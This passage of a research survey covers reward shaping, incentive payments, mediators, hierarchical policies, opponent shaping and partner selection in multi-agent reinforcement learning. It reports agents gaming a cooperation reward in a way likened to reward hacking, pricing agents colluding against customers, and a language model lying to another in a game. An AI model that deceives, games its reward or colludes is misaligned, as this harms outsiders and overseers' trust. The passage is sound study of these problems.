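Every game needed some exchange, but the right amount is hard to predict. The three Harvest maps share the same basic rule for regrowth, but only the open one needed a full common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder there because no walls divide the apples. In Clean Up, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the average return from 1,780 to 1,310, although the runs varied widely. A designer who wants the best weight has to train a new group of agents at each setting, and may have to start again when the map changes.

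### A term that agents can satisfy without helping

Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which gives each agent a target for how its rewards should compare with everyone else's. The comparison is an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle θ is 0° when the others earn nothing, 45° when they earn as much as the agent on average, and 90° when the agent earns nothing and the others earn something. The agent receives its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between θ and its target. The table compares three targets with plain individual and common rewards.

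| Game | Own reward | Target 0° | Target 45° | Target 90° | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 12 | 160 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 | 68 | 255 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,411 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 292 | 401 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 104 | 105 | 228 | 505 |

Returns generally rose with the target. However, the comparison favours 90° because Guo and colleagues chose the size of the penalty at that target and then used the same size for the other targets.

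Researchers call the 0° setting individualistic, but in Mushrooms it produced a return of 6, compared with 232 for agents that pursued only their own reward. The formula may explain the difference, because an agent reaches 0° only if its co-players receive no reward, so the penalty gives it a reason to keep their rewards low.

The 90° target has the opposite fault. An agent can meet it by giving up its own reward, even if this does little for the others. On the open Harvest map, these agents left about 38 apples unpicked, compared with 24 under a common reward, but earned far less as a group. A designer who checked only how many apples remained would have counted this as a success. Guo and colleagues report that agents sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and in extreme cases picked none. This resembles reward hacking, except that the agents exploited the term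 meant to make them cooperate.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues tested another way of comparing rewards, which they took from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0), summed over the other agents j

The weight α sets the penalty an agent receives for having less than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

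In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator now gets 4 − 4β. If β is at least 1/4, this is no more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the weights, because a lone cooperator gets −4α, while an agent that defects alongside its partner gets 1.

For β above 1/4, the game has become a stag hunt, and cooperation is the better choice only when the partner cooperates with probability above

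(1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β)

With β = 1/2 and no envy, the threshold is 1/2. Adding envy with α = 1 raises it to 5/6, because envy further reduces an agent's reward when it is exploited. But payoff mixing makes cooperation the better choice against any partner.

Apples arrive at different moments, so for Cleanup and Harvest the researchers compared running totals of recent reward, which the agents could see. These totals fade gradually, so each apple affects the comparison for many steps, which is why a guilt weight as small as 0.05 could have an effect. In a search over both weights, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the strongest results.

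Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's return was high. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. Envy didn't help in Cleanup but did in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because the envious agent fined others that took too many apples.

An agent that policed another by fining it lost 1 point, and its target lost 50. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient. In a separate two-room game, an agent could press a button to destroy the apples of a richer neighbour. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so, while ordinary agents never did. A term that protects a shared resource in one game can therefore produce pointless destruction in another.

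Hughes and colleagues also tried delaying the penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both Cleanup and Harvest, so timing mattered as well as the size of the penalties. An ordinary agent that takes too many apples gets its reward now and suffers from the shortage much later, which makes the connection hard to learn. Without the delay, the penalty arrives at about the same time as the apple. Individual rewards lead to failure in these games partly because the learning algorithm is poor at linking actions to distant effects.

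### Rewarding influence

Reward exchange and inequity aversion both require information about other agents' rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding an agent for affecting what others do. Agent k's added reward is

cₖ = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ], summed over the other agents j

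The first distribution gives agent j's probable next action after agent k's actual move. The second is the average over all the moves agent k might have made, weighted by how likely it was to make them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. Suppose agent j would go north with probability 0.9 after agent k's move, but only 0.5 on average, and would otherwise stay put. The reward is then

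0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If agent k's move made no difference, the reward would be zero.

In the first experiment, only some of the agents received this reward, while the rest learned from apples alone. Jaques and colleagues compared these mixed groups with ordinary agents and with agents that could see everyone's actions but had no influence reward. Seeing actions helped, and the influence reward eventually raised the total much further in both Cleanup and Harvest.

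One of the Cleanup groups shows how this could happen. The influencer moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so nearby agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. It had an incentive to be informative because it would have earned no influence reward from agents that ignored it. Besides the conflict of interest, poor information probably also held the ordinary groups back.

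But an agent can influence its neighbour without helping it, for example by blocking a doorway. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be non-cooperative, and that the result may depend on the task and on the balance between the two rewards. They gradually increased the weight on influence over 20 million to 350 million steps and reported the best setting they found, with five seeds. The same schedule may not work elsewhere.

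"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that influence through messages is safer than influence through actions. In its second experiment, agents sent symbols to one another, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. A listener can ignore useless messages, and it should respond only to those that help it because it learns from its own environmental reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave no reward for apples to the part of the network that chose messages.

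The argument depends on the listener continuing to learn. GPT-5 nano, whose weights were fixed, kept accepting the Qwen model's lies in Trust-and-Split. An influence reward would have encouraged those lies.

### When the partner has no shaping

Designers who want to use any of these methods must also consider agents that other people train. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with w above 1/4 cooperates with everyone, including an ordinary agent that defects every time. Measured in the original payoffs, the results for two designers are:

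| | Other designer mixes payoffs | Other designer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixes payoffs** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Payoff mixing works when one person controls the training of both agents. If each agent has a different designer who cares only about that agent's payoff, neither designer has a reason to adopt it, and the designers face the original prisoner's dilemma themselves.

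Guilt alone gives more protection in this table, since a guilty agent that expects defection does better by defecting. It gave less protection in Cleanup, where Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required nearly the whole group to have the trait. An agent that cleans the river cannot easily stop the others from eating the apples.

### Agents that pay each other

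An agent could also protect itself by giving another agent part of its reward only when that agent cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2's cooperation lowers its own reward by 1 and raises agent 1's by 3. If agent 1 gives agent 2 more than 1 for cooperating, agent 2 does better to cooperate, and as long as the transfer is less than 3, agent 1 gains as well.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, trained agents to find such payments. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function that gives rewards to the others based on what they do. Training repeats the following steps:

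1. The agents play an episode.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting both its own reward and the incentives it received.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it gave away in the first.

The adjustment in step 4 multiplies the incentive's effect on a co-player's policy by the effect of that policy change on the giver's return. An ordinary "give reward" action doesn't link the incentive to its later effect on the giver's return. The giver loses reward immediately, but the recipient may not change its behaviour until several episodes later, so the giver learns that giving is a loss.

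Yang and colleagues tested the method in Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever that lets others leave and gains 10 for leaving. Ordinary learners never achieved a positive reward, while the new agents consistently found the best outcome. The new agents also came close to an ideal division of labour in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although the proof assumes exact gradients and agents without memory.

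The results show that agents with purely individual goals can learn to cooperate if they can change one another's rewards, but not that the agents could bear the loss from giving rewards away. The penalty for giving is used only to train the incentive function and never reduces the policy's own reward. In a real system, somebody would have to fund the rewards.

The giver also needs access to its co-players' policies and gradients, or enough information about their observations, actions and rewards to model how they learn. Because a trained policy does not take reward as an input, these incentives stop working on a co-player once it stops learning.

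Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell propose formal contracts, in which agents agree in advance to binding transfers of reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to transfer 1.5 to the cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 4, and being exploited yields 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the other agent does, and when both cooperate, no transfer is made. An agent can expect 3 if it signs and 1 from the original game if it refuses, so the designers don't have to trust each other, though they do have to trust whoever detects defections and enforces the transfers.

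### When cooperation is a cartel

All these methods are meant to help agents do better as a group. If the agents are competing sellers, success means that customers pay more. Trials in Cleanup and Harvest cannot reveal this problem because those games have no customers.

The pricing market of Calvano and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the damage. Suppose each seller's program gives weight 1 − w to its own profit and w to its rival's. The equilibrium price p then satisfies

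p − 1 = 0.25(1 − w) / (1 − w − q)

where q is the quantity each seller sells at that price. Customers' surplus is the value they get from buying, beyond what they pay. For this demand formula it equals 0.25 ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25)).

| Weight on the rival's profit | Price | Profit per seller | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| 0.25 | 1.625 | 0.281 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

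With a weight of one half, each program maximises the sellers' joint profit, and the price is what a monopolist would charge. Compared with ordinary competition, the sellers together gain about 0.23 and customers lose about 0.39. A weight of one quarter, the threshold for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, raises the price a third of the way to the monopoly level.

These are single-period equilibria, so the programs need no memory and no threat of a price war. Investigators would therefore find no learned punishment and would have to inspect the reward that the firms used in training.

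Payments and contracts can do the same. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, one of them can gain about 0.07 per period by cutting its price to 1.66, which costs the other about 0.14. If the other seller instead pays it 0.1 per period to keep its price high, both are better off than they would be after the cut. Agents that learn to offer incentives would therefore profit from offering such a bribe, and a binding contract would hold both sellers to the deal.

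The problem also arises outside markets. An agent that reviews another's work has less reason to reject bad work if its own reward includes the other's. Designers therefore need to ask who is harmed when the agents cooperate before they add a reward for cooperation.

Shaping can still be useful, because the added term can also count harm to outsiders. If the sellers' programs were trained to maximise the sum of profits and customers' surplus, lowering prices to cost would increase their reward. But a firm has little reason to train its program this way, and a regulator that required it would need to estimate that surplus.

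### Putting an ethical objective first

Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2022), in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, take harm to others as a separate objective. Agents crossing a pond on the way to their own destinations, for example, should stop to rescue someone who is drowning. Each agent learns from

individual reward + wₑ · (penalties for violating moral requirements + rewards for praiseworthy acts)

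The method, called ethical embedding, looks for a weight wₑ large enough that every equilibrium of the new game is ethical. In an ethical equilibrium, each agent does as well as possible on the ethical objective, given what the others do. Among the policies that achieve this, the agent chooses one that best serves its individual goal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the ethical penalty for defecting is 1, weighted by wₑ. Defecting then yields 4 − wₑ against a cooperator and 1 − wₑ against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0 respectively. Any wₑ above 1 makes cooperation the only equilibrium. A guilt penalty could not rule out mutual defection, because it disappears when both agents defect.

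A suitable weight does not always exist. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that one does if each agent has a policy that is best for the ethical objective whatever the others do, and also best for its individual goal among the ethical policies. The proof relies on there being finitely many deterministic policies. If an unethical policy is still best at one weight, a large enough increase rules it out, so finitely many increases rule out all unethical policies.

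The condition excludes some ordinary problems, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. If the ethical objective is to avoid collisions, driving on the right is best when others do so and worst when they drive on the left. Neither side is best whatever the others do, so the theorem offers no guarantee. Even when the condition holds, the theorem concerns equilibria, which agents may fail to reach.

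Someone must also write the ethical reward, and a large weight magnifies any mistake in it. The same problem applies to the reward models OpenAI plans to use to penalise unsafe behaviour. This was easier in PROVE, because a program could check whether agents had the complete log before they accepted work.

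## Trials of hierarchical policies and other changes to training

Besides adding terms to the reward, designers can split a policy into levels, put a planner or mediator above the agents, change the learning rule or let agents choose their partners. These changes address different suspected causes of harmful strategies.

### How a hierarchical policy works

In a hierarchical policy, a higher level makes a decision g every k steps, and a lower level acts on it at every step:

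g = π_high(observation), every k steps

a = π_low(observation, g), every step

The higher level's decision may be a goal, a rule or an incentive, and each level has its own reward. In Harvest, for example, the higher level might decide every 100 steps which patch to pick apples from and how many to leave there. Its reward would be the total harvest over those 100 steps, while the lower level would be rewarded for carrying out the decision.

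The main attraction of hierarchical policies is that fewer decisions separate an action from its distant consequences, so those consequences can be discounted less. Suppose an agent strips a patch and runs short of apples 500 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that loss has a weight of only 0.007 when the agent picks the apples. If a higher level decides once every 100 steps and the same discount applies once per decision, the shortage is five decisions away and has a weight of 0.95. A higher level shared by several agents can also coordinate them by sending them to different patches, and designers can give it an objective for the whole group.

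Splitting the policy into levels does not remove a conflict of interest. If each agent's higher level is trained to maximize only that agent's reward, the agent still gains more reward by defecting. Better planning could even make the conflict worse, since the agents in Gathering that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more often.

### Tuning rewards in Capture the Flag

A higher level can also work on the training itself. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to steal the flag from each other's base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions per game, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

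The researchers therefore gave each agent its own weights for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent (which sends the opponent back to base). Training then ran in two loops:

- The inner loop adjusts the policy to maximise the discounted sum of the weighted events.
- The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop selects among 30 agents that train together. From time to time it compares two of them, and the weaker one copies the stronger one's policy and reward weights, occasionally changing a weight by 20%. Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents doubled.

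To measure teamwork, Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of identical agents collect flags on new maps without opponents:

| Training | Flags per game |
|---|---|
| Self-play with fixed weights | 9 |
| Population of agents with fixed weights | 14 |
| Population with learned weights | 23 |
| Population with learned weights and a two-speed network | 37 |

One part of the two-speed network updates at every step, and another updates only every 5 to 20 steps. Jaderberg and colleagues distinguish it from hierarchies that set explicit goals. Each row of the table changes one feature, so partners, rewards and network design all seem to have mattered, although changing them in a different order might have divided the improvement among them differently.

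A separate test found a weakness that these scores do not show. Two professional games testers practised against the agents on one fixed map. After six hours they won consistently, by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

The outer loop increased the reward for tagging because tagging helped teams win. Tagging is a legitimate part of this game, but selection for winning would also strengthen a harmful incentive if that incentive led to more wins.

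### A planner that sets taxes

In Capture the Flag, the outer loop belongs to the training procedure and is gone once training ends. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, instead made the higher level an agent in its own right, which sets taxes for self-interested workers. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. They differ in how much they earn per house. A worker's reward is the increase in its utility:

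u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

Here C is the number of coins it has, L is its total labour, and η makes each extra coin worth less than the one before.

At the start of each 100-step tax year, the planner chooses a tax rate for every income bracket. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. In one version, the planner is rewarded for increasing the product of equality and productivity, which is measured as total income. For example, a tax that raises equality from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers total income from 1,000 to 900 coins raises this product from 500 to 630. In another version, the planner maximises the workers' average utility, with more weight on low earners.

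The two levels are hard to train together because each change in taxes alters what the workers gain from their labour, and the workers' response alters what the taxes achieve. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers under random taxes, so that they learned to respond to many rates, and then let the planner learn.

They compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula gives the best taxes for an economy in which each worker makes a single decision that affects nobody else's income from work. In such an economy, the planner learned almost the same taxes. In the larger simulation, it improved on the formula:

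| Workers | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

Part of the reason is that the workers in the larger simulation affect one another. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled workers earned less, even though their incomes were below that bracket. The most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, which lowered the price the others received.

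High earners also learned to lower their taxes by moving income between years. The planner's rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower just above that. For example, suppose the rate is 50% between 40 and 160 coins and zero elsewhere. A worker that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 60 coins a year, or 120 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only 60. The workers did not do this under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income. The planner improved both measures despite this tax avoidance, because it had learned alongside workers that were looking for such loopholes.

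*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that workers can respond only through the actions in the simulation, whereas real workers might hide income or move away. An earlier paper from the planner's project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity under the planner's taxes than under other taxes, including Saez's. When people took the place of the simulated workers, an AI-designed tax only matched Saez's on this trade-off, though it did better on welfare weighted towards low earners. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore have depended on the simulated workers it had trained with.

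### Mediators that agents can refuse

A planner's taxes apply to every worker, whereas an agent can refuse a mediator. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent either act for itself or commit, which means that the mediator acts on its behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate if both agents commit and defect for any agent that commits alone. With the payoffs used earlier, the game becomes:

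| | Cooperate | Defect | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Commit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Committing is never worse than defecting, and it earns 2c more on average when the other agent commits with probability c. Independent learners therefore have a reason to commit as soon as there is some chance that the other will. Leaving the agents' own rewards unchanged also protects the agents. An agent trained to value its partner's payoff can get 0 against a defector, while one that commits gets 1.

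Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents, in variants of the prisoner's dilemma and of a public goods game. An agent could commit only once every k steps, and each commitment lasted k steps. A longer commitment gave the mediator more power to improve the outcome.

A mediator trained only to maximise the total reward of the agents it acted for could fail because agents refused to commit to it. Suppose three agents in a public goods game have 1 coin each, and every coin they contribute doubles in value before being split three ways. If all three contribute, each gets 2. If only two commit, the mediator does best for them by contributing both coins, which gives them 1.33 each. But the third agent keeps its coin and gets 2.33, so it does better by staying out. Ivanov and colleagues added constraints to the mediator's training to make committing worthwhile in such cases.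 In this example, the mediator could keep everyone's coins whenever an agent stays out, leaving that agent with only 1.

The two committed agents each lose 0.33 whenever the mediator carries out that threat. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) object in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* that punishing agents for staying out tends to harm everyone. Their mediator instead looks for improvements that leave none of the agents it acts for worse off. They report large gains in total welfare in random games, a restaurant recommendation game and a sequential social dilemma.

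A mediator that sets prices for competing sellers acts as a cartel manager. It could charge the monopoly price if both sellers commit and the competitive price otherwise, so each seller would earn more by committing than by staying out when the other commits. The US case about hotels that delegated their pricing to one provider involves a similar arrangement. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the rate of commitment as a general measure of cooperation, but in this market it would measure collusion.

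### Objections to a higher level

The higher level may have the wrong objective. An outer loop that tuned two pricing programs for the sellers' joint profit would lead them to the monopoly price, even if every part of the training worked as designed. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and use its results to conceal what they had done.

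The freedom to refuse limits this risk for the agents themselves. When McAleer and colleagues gave their mediator a wrong model of what the agents wanted, performance fell only to what it was without a mediator. Agents can also choose the higher level by voting. In *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), Q-learning agents vote by majority on setting up a "Sovereign" that changes their rewards. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models propose mediators for a game and select one by approval voting. But customers and other outsiders can neither vote nor opt out.

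A higher level that sets goals for all the agents can also make them all fail at once. Suppose ten agents choose their goals independently, and each chooses a harmful one 1% of the time. All ten will almost never do so together. If a higher level instead chooses one goal for all ten, and chooses a harmful one 1% of the time, the average number of agents with a harmful goal is the same. But when the higher level chooses badly, no agents with other goals remain to limit the damage. The difference is smaller for copies of one language model, which already tend to make the same mistakes. A single higher level also gives overseers one place to look for a harmful goal.

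Training the lower level to defer creates another problem. An agent rewarded for reaching whatever goal it receives has no reason to reject a bad one, and it may carry this habit into other settings, as OpenAI suspects its agents did after training with subagents. The simulated taxpayers pursued their own rewards instead of deferring, so they looked for ways around the planner's rules. A possible compromise is to let the higher level set goals within limits that the lower level learns to enforce. PROVE offers some support for this, since its agents learned to reject unverified work even when the feedback marked the rejection as wrong.

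None of these trials set out to measure harm to outsiders. Jaderberg and colleagues measured wins and flags, Zheng and colleagues measured the workers' own income and welfare, and Ivanov and colleagues' mediator maximises the rewards of the agents it acts for. The results therefore do not show whether a higher level would protect an outsider such as a customer. PROVE reported both rule-breaking and success at the task, and a trial of a hierarchical policy could do the same.

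### Opponent shaping

Another approach keeps each agent's reward the same but changes how the agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* proposes a learning rule called LOLA, which is related to Advantage Alignment, the later method that Piche and colleagues used on language models.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will take one ordinary learning step of size η:

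Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

It then tries to maximise its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, this leads to the update

Δθ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where δ is agent 1's own step size. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

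LOLA's extra term can lead agents to hunt stag in the stag hunt where hunting hare always gives 3. If the agents hunt stag with probabilities p and q, the ordinary slope for agent 1 is 4q − 3, and the extra term adds 16ηp. When both probabilities are 0.5, the slope rises from −1 to 8η − 1. This is still negative with η = 0.1, but with η = 0.25 it is 1, and both agents learn to hunt stag. At this η, the threshold for a pair that starts with equal probabilities falls from 0.75 to 0.375, the same as when each agent received the average of the two payoffs.

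In a prisoner's dilemma without memory, the extra term is zero. Agent 2's slope is −1 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no way to influence what agent 2 learns. The experiments therefore used a repeated game in which each agent remembers the last round. An agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Each agent loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. The results below are from 50 training runs:

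| Both agents use | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learning, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The game and the rewards were the same throughout, so the difference in results came from the learning rule. LOLA also helped in matching pennies, where ordinary gradient learners do not converge. With exact gradients, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium of showing heads half the time in 98.8% of cases, compared with 0% for ordinary learners.

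Designers with separate interests have a reason to adopt LOLA, but not payoff mixing, because LOLA was the better choice whether the other designer used LOLA or ordinary learning. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent lost 1.28 per round and an ordinary learner lost 1.99. Against a LOLA agent, a LOLA agent lost 1.04 and an ordinary learner lost 1.54. A more elaborate version that anticipated LOLA's own updates did worse against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA did.

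LOLA requires a lot of information about the other agent. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's policy parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from each other's behaviour, this fell to about 60%.

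LOLA also has each agent treat the other as an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can even push agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA addresses the first of these faults by trying to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and a method called SOS addresses the second by mixing LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees.

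Opponent shaping works by influencing how the other agent learns, so it would not help a trained agent work with a finished product that no longer learns. It could do harm among sellers that are still learning, because a seller that shapes its rival's learning has an incentive to teach the rival that undercutting is unprofitable. That would be the kind of learned punishment that the pricing audit did not find in ordinary Q-learners.

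### Choosing partners

In the partner-selection experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, every agent chooses a partner in each round based on the others' last moves, and the pair then plays one prisoner's dilemma. One network learns whom to choose and another learns how to play, and both are rewarded only with the game's payoffs.

When agents choose partners at random, cooperating does not affect how many games an agent plays, so defecting always earns more. Once agents look for cooperators, those with a record of cooperating play more games. A defector that nobody chooses plays only the game it starts itself, which earns it at most 4. A cooperator that two others choose plays three games and earns 9 if all its partners cooperate.

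The agents took a long time to reach that point:

| Episodes (approximate) | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | Nearly all defect, because they cannot yet choose partners well |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | They choose partners that cooperated last time, mostly to exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | They retaliate against defectors, and mutual cooperation overtakes exploitation at about 10,000 |
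| After 15,000 | Most play tit-for-tat, and most games end in mutual cooperation |

If the experiment had stopped at 4,000 episodes, partner selection would have appeared to help exploiters. The result also depended on how often agents tried random moves. Agents that explored too little failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes, while those that explored too much went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end.

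Choosing partners does not exclude defectors completely, because an agent cannot refuse a partner that chooses it. Agents therefore also have to retaliate against defectors. An agent that retaliates has a defection as its last recorded move, so others are less likely to choose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperate avoid this penalty and benefit from the punishment that others carry out. In the third stage they earned the most, and inequality was highest. A longer record might let agents tell punishment from exploitation.

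Partner selection rewards whatever traits agents look for. In this game they look for cooperation, which harms nobody. If agents could choose who reviews their work, they would have a reason to prefer reviewers that approve everything, and careful reviewers would be left out.
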